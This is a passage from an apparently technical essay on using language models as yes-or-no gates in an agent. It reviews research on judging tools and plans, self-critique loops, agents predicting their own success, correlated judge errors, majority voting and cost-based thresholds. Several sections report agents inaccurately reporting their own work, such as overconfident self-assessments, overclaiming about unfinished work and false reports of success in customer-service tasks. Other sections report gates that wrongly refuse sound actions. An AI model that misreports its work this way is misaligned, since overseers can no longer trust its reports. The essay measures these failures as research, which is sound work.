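The models' answers depended on whether a tool pushes in the right direction, but hardly on how much it helps. No model answered yes reliably more often at a gain of 3 than at a gain of 1. The typical model answered yes 40% of the time for actions with a gain of 0, such as the ice bath for someone slightly hot, almost as often as for helpful actions.

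This isn't clearly a mistake. All the zero-gain questions in the main set involve slight overshoots, and a person might reasonably call an ice bath wise for someone who is a little too hot, since they can get out early. Dong and colleagues didn't test people, and they say the result may come from their rule. The models were better at spotting plainer cases of waste. When nothing needed fixing, the typical rate of yes answers was 8%. When a tool lacked something it needed, such as electricity, the rate was 29%, compared with 66% when the tool had what it needed.

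If the same holds for mining tools, a model could be good at recognising that a pickaxe suits stone and a sword doesn't, but poor at saying which of two pickaxes is better. That would be another reason to ask whether a single tool can do the job. FLIPACT contains only single tools, so it doesn't test comparisons between them.

### What size, reasoning and training change

Larger models in a family were usually more sensitive. In the Qwen3 family, the slope rose from 0.34 for the model with 4 billion parameters to 0.58 for the one with 32 billion. Size doesn't determine the criterion, though. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so updating to a new release of the same size may turn a gate that blocks too much into one that allows too much.

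Turning reasoning on raised sensitivity only in models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. It mainly made several larger models less reluctant. For example, the criterion of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 2.67 to 1.57.

Dong and colleagues then trained four models on half of the questions with their correct answers. Accuracy on the other half rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, sensitivity increased, and the criterion moved close to zero. Training on shuffled answers lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the correct answers. But the gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks, where the effects varied from model to model and shuffled answers produced changes just as large. The models probably learned more about these tools and this rule than about judging tools in general.

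A different kind of training changed the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. The researchers added a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations that made it readier to say yes, then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the modified model. Accuracy on unseen questions rose by one to five points, and the copies were also readier to act on six other benchmarks. This improved results where a model had started out reluctant, but usually worsened them elsewhere. Most of the change on FLIPACT was a stronger preference for the word "Yes".

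A developer therefore needs to know which way a gate errs before correcting it. When Dong and colleagues always pushed models towards acting, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on yes cases and accuracy on no cases) clearly fell in 12 of 25 model-benchmark pairs. When they set the direction and strength using fifty labelled examples from the same benchmark, it fell in one. The examples have to come from the task itself because a model's criterion on FLIPACT didn't reliably predict its criterion on four other benchmarks, although sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with sensitivity on three of them.

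All 44 models are open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and most answered without reasoning. The questions share one template and concern everyday physical problems. So the finding that 18 of 21 models are reluctant may not hold for a frontier model that reasons before judging a tool such as a pickaxe.

### Yes-or-no questions about plans

Formal planning models can supply the labels for questions about actions and plans. Such a model lists the facts that must hold before each action and the facts that the action changes. In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) used models of 13 small worlds to generate questions with provable answers. One example in IBM's *ACPBench* repository is whether a ferry at location l1 can travel to location l0. Other questions cover whether a list of actions is a valid plan and whether an action could ever become possible.

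Kokel and colleagues make an invalid plan by starting from a valid one and, for instance, replacing a step with an action whose conditions don't hold. The result still looks like a plan, so it is a better test than a random list of actions. The same method would work for mining plans, where removing "place a table" makes the later steps impossible.

In the 2024 paper, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question. GPT-4o correctly answered 97% of yes-or-no questions about whether an action was possible right now, but only 62% about whether a plan was valid and 58% about whether an action could ever become possible. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 90% on the plan questions and 73% on the future-action questions. GPT-4o averaged 82% over all seven kinds of question with two worked examples and written reasoning, but 67% without either. `Rule_4_mine` also prompts the model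 without examples or written reasoning.

Training helped here too, raising a small IBM model's score from 51% to 96% in the worlds it had trained on and from 45% to 81% in five new ones. Unlike the gains on FLIPACT, much of this improvement carried over to new worlds, and some of it to writing plans. On PlanBench, a separate benchmark, training raised the model's score from 24 to 44 for plans that stack blocks, but only from 14 to 15 for delivery plans.

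These scores are old. On its project page, IBM calls the performance of GPT-OSS-120B, a newer open reasoning model, "decent enough" on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but says it still struggles when it has to write out the answer. Kokel et al. found in *ACPBench Hard* (2026) that most models scored below 65% in that harder format. Models have also become much better at writing plans. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four sets from PlanBench without outside help. Dong and colleagues tested four open models on 170 of ACPBench's yes-or-no questions, and all four were biased against answering that an action was possible.

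*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for frontier models. A Petri net describes a system as places that hold tokens and transitions that consume and produce them, much as a recipe consumes wood and produces a pickaxe. One set of questions is about whether the system can reach a deadlock, where nothing more can happen, and another is about whether the numbers of tokens stay below some limit forever. Each score below is the percentage of 200 questions answered correctly. The right answer is yes for half of them.

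| Model and reasoning effort | Deadlock, easy | Deadlock, hard | Limit, easy | Limit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 99.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 99.0 | 51.5 | 91.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 98.5 | 82.5 | 94.0 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 98.5 | 62.0 | 90.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 99.5 | 55.5 | 96.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 96.0 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 50.0 |

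These models answer easy deadlock questions almost perfectly, but most drop towards the 50% expected from guessing on hard ones. Whether a model is reliable can also depend on how much it reasons. Turning off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning lowered its overall score to about the level of guessing, even when the prompt told it to reason in writing. Reasoning had a much smaller effect in FLIPACT, probably because judging a humidifier takes two facts, whereas checking a Petri net for deadlock requires searching many possible states.

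GPT-5.6 Luna scored exactly 50.0% on the hard limit questions at all three effort levels. A model that always gives the same answer would get this score on a balanced set. Koussios and colleagues also found that most models did better on these questions when the right answer was "false", so Luna may have answered "false" throughout. Accuracy can't distinguish this from random guessing, but *H* and *F* could.

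A plan to make a pickaxe is far simpler than a hard Petri net, so a capable model should usually judge it correctly. But long plans with shared materials are more like hard Petri nets, so a developer should test the model on plans as long as those the agent produces.

### Predicting one's own success

An agent can also ask itself whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

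The distinction between skill and readiness also applies here, since an agent can rank its chances sensibly and still attempt too much if all its estimates are too high. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose contracts so that a model could solve about half, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and earned about nothing. Claude hadn't become better at telling good contracts from bad ones, so its gain came from accepting fewer.

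More information didn't reliably improve the estimates. On longer tasks, where models fixed bugs in real software, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. GPT-4o's estimates started out too high and it was the weakest model on the tasks, so this result may not apply to stronger agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), confidence fell during the work, but by similar amounts whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. An agent that stopped when its confidence dropped would therefore abandon good attempts along with bad ones.

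Some later models overestimate their own performance, and others underestimate it. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated their finished programs about 20 points too high on average, and gave high scores even to failures. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its programs too low, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86% to two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. A downward correction that works for Opus 4.8 would therefore make Opus 5's estimates worse.

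A model may also have little special knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would flatter a user. Frontier models did no better than small ones, and their predictions matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. The study tested predictions of habits, not of success at a task. But if the same is true of success, an agent's forecast is mostly a guess about how AI models in general would do, and the agent's past results on similar tasks may be a better guide.

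## What wrong answers do to a plan

The harm a gate's errors do depends on how often they happen, how the code combines the answers, and what the agent does after a wrong one.

### One wrong answer in the mine

If the agent has no pickaxe and the model wrongly answers yes about its wood sword, the agent can waste a swing at the rock. `Rule_4_mine` leaves its loop at the first "True", so no later answer can correct this one. The failed swing doesn't change the inventory, so a second attempt triggers the same questions, and a model that answers consistently will repeat the mistake. But the agent has seen the first attempt fail, which gives it a reason to try something else.

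A false no about a stone pickaxe can take longer to correct, because the agent may go and make a wood one. The function returns a message beginning "Action failed", although the agent hasn't tried anything. Making the new pickaxe takes materials and a table, and that action must pass its own rules, including `Rule_7_make`, whose list of materials also comes from a model. One false no can therefore make the agent depend on several more model answers, any of which could be wrong.

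If the agent instead keeps proposing to mine, it reaches the limit on attempts and the last proposal goes ahead anyway. The false no then adds several model calls but no time in the game.

Zhou and colleagues don't count such detours, but one of their experiments shows how much bad rules can lower an agent's reward. WALL-E 2.0 normally prunes its rules, keeping only those that correct the world model's mistakes. Without pruning, its average reward in Mars fell from 6.7 to 1.5, below the 3.6 earned by an agent with no rules and no world model. The fault there was noisy or conflicting rules, whereas here it is a wrong reply inside a sensible rule, but either can block a good action.

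### Six chances to open one gate, ten gates to pass

Suppose the agent carries six unsuitable items and no pickaxe, and the model has a 5% chance of a false yes on each. The gate stays shut only if all six answers are right. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly opens is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%

The errors probably aren't independent, since the same model answers the same question each time. The gate wrongly opens between 5% of the time, if all six mistakes always happen together, and 30% of the time, if no two ever do. A developer who knows only each answer's 5% error rate can't narrow that range.

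An average error rate can also hide a high error rate for one item. If the sword gets a false yes 30% of the time and the other five items never do, the average is still 5%, but the gate wrongly opens 30% of the time. This uneven pattern may be more realistic for mining tools, because few models would mistake a sapling for a pickaxe. The risk also depends on the number of items. In the unmodified game, an agent without a pickaxe can carry only saplings, wood and a wood sword, and three independent 5% chances of a false yes give a 14% chance that the gate wrongly opens.

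Extra items make the gate less likely to close wrongly, because it closes only if the model rejects every item. With a stone pickaxe and the same six unsuitable items, the gate would wrongly close 3.7% of the time if the model had an independent 5% chance of error on each item. In some of the other cases, the model wrongly rejects the pickaxe but also wrongly accepts a sapling, so the agent gets through for the wrong reason.

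A plan that must pass ten gates has the opposite problem. Suppose every action in it is sound and each gate has a 5% chance of a false no. With independent errors, the chance that at least one gate blocks the plan is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

Depending on how the errors overlap, anywhere from 5% to 50% of sound plans are wrongly refused at least once. The average is half a wrong refusal per plan in every case, and overlap determines only whether many plans get one refusal each or a few plans get several. If the errors are independent, each gate would need a false-no rate of about 1% for 90% of sound plans to pass all ten gates.

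### Trying again after a refusal

A refusal does less damage if the agent can come up with another good proposal. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a chain of steps in which a model keeps making proposals until a judge accepts one. Let ε be the share of proposals that are wrong, *f* the judge's false-yes rate and *r* its false-no rate. The share of accepted proposals that are wrong is then

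*q* = ε*f* / (ε*f* + (1 − ε)(1 − *r*))

and the chance that a chain of *n* steps contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

If 20% of proposals are wrong and the judge makes each kind of error 10% of the time, *q*, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong, is 2.7%. A chain of ten steps then goes wrong 24% of the time, compared with 89% without a judge. Each step takes an average of 1.35 proposals. Only false yeses put errors into the plan, because a false no just uses up more calls. In this model, the judge helps whenever it accepts wrong proposals less often than right ones.

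Real loops may do worse than the formula predicts because it assumes the judge has the same error rates on every problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a model that checked software fixes was more lenient on easy problems. Accounting for this cut the error in forecasts of the success rate from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points. A better planner can also be harder to check. For 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers), wrong answers from a large Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a small one.

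Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how much the two models' errors overlap, and says a judge adds most when it reads evidence the first model didn't use. A second model that knows the same Minecraft facts may add little in Mars, but it could help a lot if it reads a record of what happened in that world.

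### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

Some planning systems use this kind of loop for whole plans, with one model both writing and judging them. The best-known early test had discouraging results. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a required order. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote a plan, then used a separate prompt to judge it and explain any faults. The loop ended when the judge approved the plan or after 15 rounds.

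GPT-4 solved 40 problems on its first try and 55 with a self-critique loop, in which it judged its own plans. It solved 88 when a sound verifier, a program that never accepts an invalid plan, judged the plans instead. In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

The second figure makes the judge look more permissive than it is, because Valmeekam and colleagues tested the judge only on final plans, and most plans became final because the judge had approved them. To measure the judge's own error rate, a developer has to test it on all the plans it sees, including those it rejects. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on a separate set of Blocksworld plans and found a false-yes rate of only 18.6%. Even at that rate, a model that writes only invalid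 plans has a 95% chance of getting one approved within 15 rounds, if each verdict is independent.

Stechly and colleagues ran the loop on four tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours. The other two tasks are Blocksworld and a version of it with misleading names for the actions.

| Task | First answer right | After self-critique | With a sound verifier | False yes | False no |
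|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In three of the four tasks, GPT-4 would have done better to keep its first answer. This can happen when the judge rejects a right answer, because the model then has to replace it and the replacement may be wrong. In graph colouring, the judge accepted wrong answers more often than right ones (6.5% versus 4.2%). Its overall accuracy was still 72% because most of the test answers were wrong and it rejected most of those.

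False noes can't explain everything. With the Game of 24 figures, the formula above predicts that about 29% of accepted answers would be right, but the loop solved only 3% of the problems. For Blocksworld it predicts 75%, and the loop solved 55%. The limit of 15 rounds accounts for little of these gaps. One likely reason is that the later attempts weren't fresh, because each prompt contained all the earlier answers and GPT-4's criticisms of them, which were often mistaken. In graph colouring, for instance, the criticisms mentioned links that didn't exist. Some problems were also too hard for GPT-4. Fifteen fresh attempts checked by a sound verifier solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems, but they would have solved nearly all of them if each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success on every problem.

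Stechly and colleagues varied how much feedback a sound verifier gave, to separate the effect of the judge's verdict from that of its criticism. They conclude that the extra detail made very little difference. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong, and 87% when it included the first error.

### Why self-critique worked for Gemini

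Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got a very different result on Blocksworld in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Their self-critique loop raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a sound verifier.

| | Valmeekam and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, October 2024 |
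| Worked examples for planning | 1 | 16 |
| Worked examples for judging | none | 8 |
| Instructions to the judge | check the plan and give feedback in any form | check each action's conditions and write out the resulting state |
| Loop ends | on one approval or after 15 rounds | on approval by a majority of five verdicts or after 10 rounds |
| First plan valid | 40% | 49.8% |
| Valid after self-critique | 55% | 89.3% |

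Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the judge's prompt one after another to find out which differences mattered. They used 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks, and Gemini solved 55% to 57% of them on the first try.

| Judge | Solved after the loop | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, five verdicts | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Eight examples, one verdict | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
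| Also no formal definition of the actions | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also no numbered steps for checking an action | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also no instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

Most of the gain came from the checking instructions, and the worked examples hardly mattered. With the last prompt, Gemini still had to reason step by step about the plan, but the loop improved its score by only about one point. Problems took an average of 3.4 calls, and each needs at least two, one for the plan and one for the verdict, so the judge usually approved the first plan or one soon after it. This suggests that the gain was small because a prompt that asks only whether a plan is correct tends to lead to false yeses. Even with the full prompt, false yeses were the most common error, and false noes were very rare.

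The gain also depends on the model. With the same detailed instructions and no judging examples, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B gained nothing on Blocksworld. A good judge also can't make up for a weak planner. On a set of hard delivery problems, self-critique raised Gemini from 18.9% to 32.8%, and even a sound verifier raised it only to 38.8%.

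The two results are therefore compatible. GPT-4 judged poorly in 2023 when asked vaguely for a verdict, and a later model judged fairly well when given detailed instructions. `Rule_4_mine` is closer to the first case, because it requires a one-word answer and gives the model no conditions to check.

### Using a judge to steer a search

A judge can also guide a plan while the model is still writing it. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using a judge on database queries and school mathematics problems. The simpler method, re-ranking, has the model write several complete answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Tree search builds answers piece by piece and uses the judge's scores to decide which unfinished answer to extend.

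Chen and colleagues controlled the judge's accuracy by computing scores from the known right answers and inverting a set share of them. At an accuracy of 80% or less, tree search did worse than re-ranking. It did better only at about 90%, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Tree search probably needs a more accurate judge because a wrong score affects all the work that follows from it, whereas in re-ranking a wrong score affects only one finished answer.

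Judges at the time mostly fell short of 90%. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the right query to a wrong one in about 76% of pairs, but it scored 94% on the mathematics problems. The 90% figure isn't a general requirement, because it comes from two kinds of task and a small model that wrote the answers, and newer judges may well exceed it. But a developer can't assume that a judge good enough to choose between finished plans is good enough to guide a search.

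### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these self-critique experiments with a 2026 frontier reasoning model. Blocksworld would now be a weak test, since newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash solve nearly all problems of this kind. One figure is also unlikely to hold for every model. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs. Prompts that asked for reasoning or an explicit plan raised success by up to 20 percentage points for three models, but no strategy helped the fourth.

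The closest recent evidence concerns checks made while a plan is running. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash predicts what an action will do, then judges whether the result matches. A failed check interrupts the plan. The model judged 202 of 232 easy cases correctly (87%), but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), in which it had to work out how objects or their relations had changed. At 65% accuracy, if errors were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of getting all five checks right in a plan with five hard checks.

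*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a check at the end of customer-service tasks. In retail cases, the check rejected 83 of 137 failures and 16 of 92 successes. With the check, the share of all cases in which the agent wrongly reported success fell from 57% to 21%. In a smaller airline test, it rejected 25 of 41 failures and 7 of 17 successes. Whether catching more failures justifies rejecting some successes depends on the task. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) suggests that in exploratory or creative work, missing a valid plan can be worse than occasionally accepting an invalid one.

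Less is known about agents that keep what they learn, such as WALL-E. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents in the physical world, found no study that counts how many code changes are written, approved and stored but then fail an independent check.

### When the judgement is right and the action is wrong

Besides acting on wrong judgements, agents make correct judgements and then act against them. Stechly and colleagues saw a small example in the Game of 24. Of the expressions that equal 24, GPT-4 calculated the value of 81.6% correctly but approved only 79.1%. Three studies from October 2026 measured this gap between judgement and action in agents.

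In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze with a key and a locked door, and gave it the full map at every step. They estimated the model's belief about its position from its internal activations, and the value it placed on each square from its past choices. The gap is the estimated value the model loses by not choosing the best action given that estimated belief. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

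These numbers are only as reliable as the estimated values, which were poor. The values predicted 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would predict 25%. In three examples that are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this more directly by asking models separate questions about the next action and about the facts, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The questions covered 19,663 situations from household games, customer service and other tasks. They tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list without writing out reasoning, including Jev, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they answered every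 factual question correctly 73% to 85% of the time.

Some of these apparent errors were as good as the expected action. When the researchers played out the consequences, this was true of 96% of GPT-6.1's apparent errors after correct reading in one cooking game and 34% in another game. Misreading tended to do more harm. Across the better fast systems, 20% of wrong actions after a misread fact made the cooking game's goal unreachable, compared with 6% after correct reading.

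In a further test, Li and colleagues wrote situations with an explicit procedure in which the agent must apply the first of four rules whose condition holds. Jev chose the right action 79% of the time when given the full history and 100% when given a plain list of the facts. When ordinary code applied the procedure to Jev's factual answers, the action was right 99.6% of the time. This is good evidence for gates that collect narrow answers and leave the decision to code.

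The advantage has limits. GPT-6.1 scored 93% from the full history, and most of its errors were misreadings, so adding its own factual answers didn't help. Real situations often have no complete procedure for code to apply, and there even correct answers to the factual questions added no more than about 7 points for most systems. In the household game, Jev gained 16 points when given the next sub-goal, but it named that sub-goal correctly on its own only two thirds of the time.

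### A rule that acts on the model's judgement

The clearest case for a gate comes from agents that kept using a broken search tool. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten paragraphs to search and eight actions to answer each question. In the worst condition, every search returned a paragraph from another question. After each result, the researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for a one-word verdict, useful or useless.

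The models called 97% to 100% of these results useless, but most kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and stopped to answer only one of them. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Describing the rule in the prompt helped only partly, and showing the smaller models a running count of their own verdicts didn't make them stop based on that count. Zhang and colleagues then put the rule into code, so that after five "useless" verdicts in a row the agent could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate rose from 50% to 60% across six conditions, including some in which the tool worked or recovered. The four open models also improved. Claude Sonnet 5, which already based its decision to stop partly on the evidence,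 improved from 40% to 51% with the broken tool, but its average gain across the six conditions was two points, which could have been chance.

The search rule combines answers much more safely than `Rule_4_mine` because it needs five dismissals in a row, whereas a single wrong yes is enough to cause an error in `Rule_4_mine`. All but one of the models wrongly dismissed at most 23% of the useful paragraphs they found. At a 23% rate, five independent wrong dismissals in a row would happen about 6 times in 10,000.

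For several models, being told how many actions they had left raised success as much as the rule did or more, though the smaller ones then tended to search until the last action. The rule's limit of five suited tools that recovered within three failures, but it could make an agent give up too early on a slower one. The rule also depended less on the model's judgement than it might seem. In an exploratory test, code that labelled a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the model's judgements.

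## Asking again, setting a threshold, or declining to answer

The simplest way to improve a gate without replacing the model is to ask it the same question several times and act on the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If errors were independent, a majority vote of five answers would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.9%. But a model's errors on the same question are rarely independent. Suppose a model always answers 8 questions in 100 wrongly and gets each of the others wrong 2% of the time. A single answer is wrong about 9.8% of the time, and five votes only reduce this to 8.0%, because voting removes nearly all the occasional mistakes but can't correct the questions the model always gets wrong.

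Mistakes that persist when the model is asked again can be common. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B checked coding agents' work against yes-or-no criteria, nine times each. For 19.8% of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right. Its individual answers on those criteria were correct only 10.5% of the time, so a majority vote over more answers is even less likely to be correct.

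Extra votes can therefore raise accuracy at first and then lower it, as *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 70 questions in 100, and 45% of the time on the other 30. Accuracy is 69.5% with one answer per question and 80.0% with a majority vote of nine. As the number of votes grows without limit, accuracy falls to 70%, because the majority answer is eventually wrong on all 30 harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most problems in a set of hard science questions.

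Some recent judges are also so consistent that majority voting rarely changes the verdict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made 774 judgements about whether an agent had been honest about work it left unfinished. When the researchers repeated each judgement eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were less consistent. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases, and it took about 11 votes to match that majority 95% of the time.

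### Asking several models

Votes from different models are more useful if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using 71 models answering the same four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are always the same, so the important figure is how often the models are wrong about the same question.

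A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. But on two other sets of questions, the best single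 judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Frontier models also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be wrong about 1.8% of the time. It was wrong 6.7% of the time because the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open models made the errors less correlated but lowered the panel's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, the larger panel was more accurate than the original three, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

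Weak judges can also outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. So a developer with labelled test cases should find the best single judge before paying for a panel.

### Letting the model reason first

Reasoning before answering can correct mistakes that a model would otherwise repeat in every vote. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports average scores of 84.5 with reasoning and 75.6 without it on comparisons of chatbot answers in many languages. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), where a judge chooses the better of two pieces of code, models without built-in reasoning scored below 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B did better than a 70-billion-parameter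 model trained as a judge.

Reasoning tends to help less when a model already judges well. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and the gain in accuracy shrank as the models got larger. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency instead of accuracy. Removing the reasoning step made judges less consistent on easy comparisons, but on hard ones a few of the best models stayed as consistent or improved slightly. Both results resemble Dong and colleagues' finding that, for questions about tools, reasoning improved sensitivity only in the smallest models.

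Reasoning can also make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with several possible answers, agreement between reasoned answers can therefore come from a shared mistake. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by the model's confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none clearly beat a simple majority vote.

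### Acting only when two answers agree

A gate can also send the model two versions of a question and accept the verdict only if the answers are compatible. For a comparison, these are the two versions used in the swap test. For a single tool, they could be "Will the player receive stone?" and "Will the player fail to receive stone?" The table applies this check to the two error patterns from the voting example, assuming that a permanent mistake affects both versions.

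| | Independent 10% errors | Mostly permanent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the gate uses one answer | 10% | 9.8% |
| Right when the gate needs two | 81% | 88.4% |
| Wrong when the gate needs two | 1% | 8.0% |
| Left unanswered | 18% | 3.6% |

When errors are independent, the gate avoids nine tenths of its wrong verdicts but leaves almost a fifth of the questions unanswered. When errors are permanent, it leaves few questions unanswered but still gives most of its wrong verdicts. The method works best when the errors come from a preference for a word or a position, because the model's answers then contradict each other.

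A model can choose the same answer every time it is asked and still be wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gave the specialised judge Jev multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders. Voting across the orders corrected few of Jev's errors, and some of its unanimous answers were wrong. Among models built to reproduce Jev, unanimous answers were right only 30% to 66% of the time.

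The code still needs a rule for conflicting answers. If it treats every conflict as a no and the errors are independent, the false-yes rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the false-no rate rises from 10% to 19%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

If the model supplies a probability, the developer can build those costs into the gate. Let *p* be the probability that yes is right, *C₁* the cost of wrongly opening the gate, and *C₂* the cost of wrongly keeping it shut. Opening the gate has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C₁*, and keeping it shut has an expected cost of *pC₂*. Opening is cheaper when

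(1 − *p*)*C₁* < *pC₂*, or *p* > *C₁* / (*C₁* + *C₂*)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a wrong opening is relative to a wrong refusal. If a wrong opening is nine times as harmful, the gate should open only when *p* is above 0.9. That might suit a command that deletes files. For mining stone, where a wrong refusal can do more harm, the ratio could be reversed, which makes the threshold 0.1. Code that acts on whichever word is more probable in effect uses a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both errors are equally harmful. Moving the threshold changes the gate's criterion but not its sensitivity.

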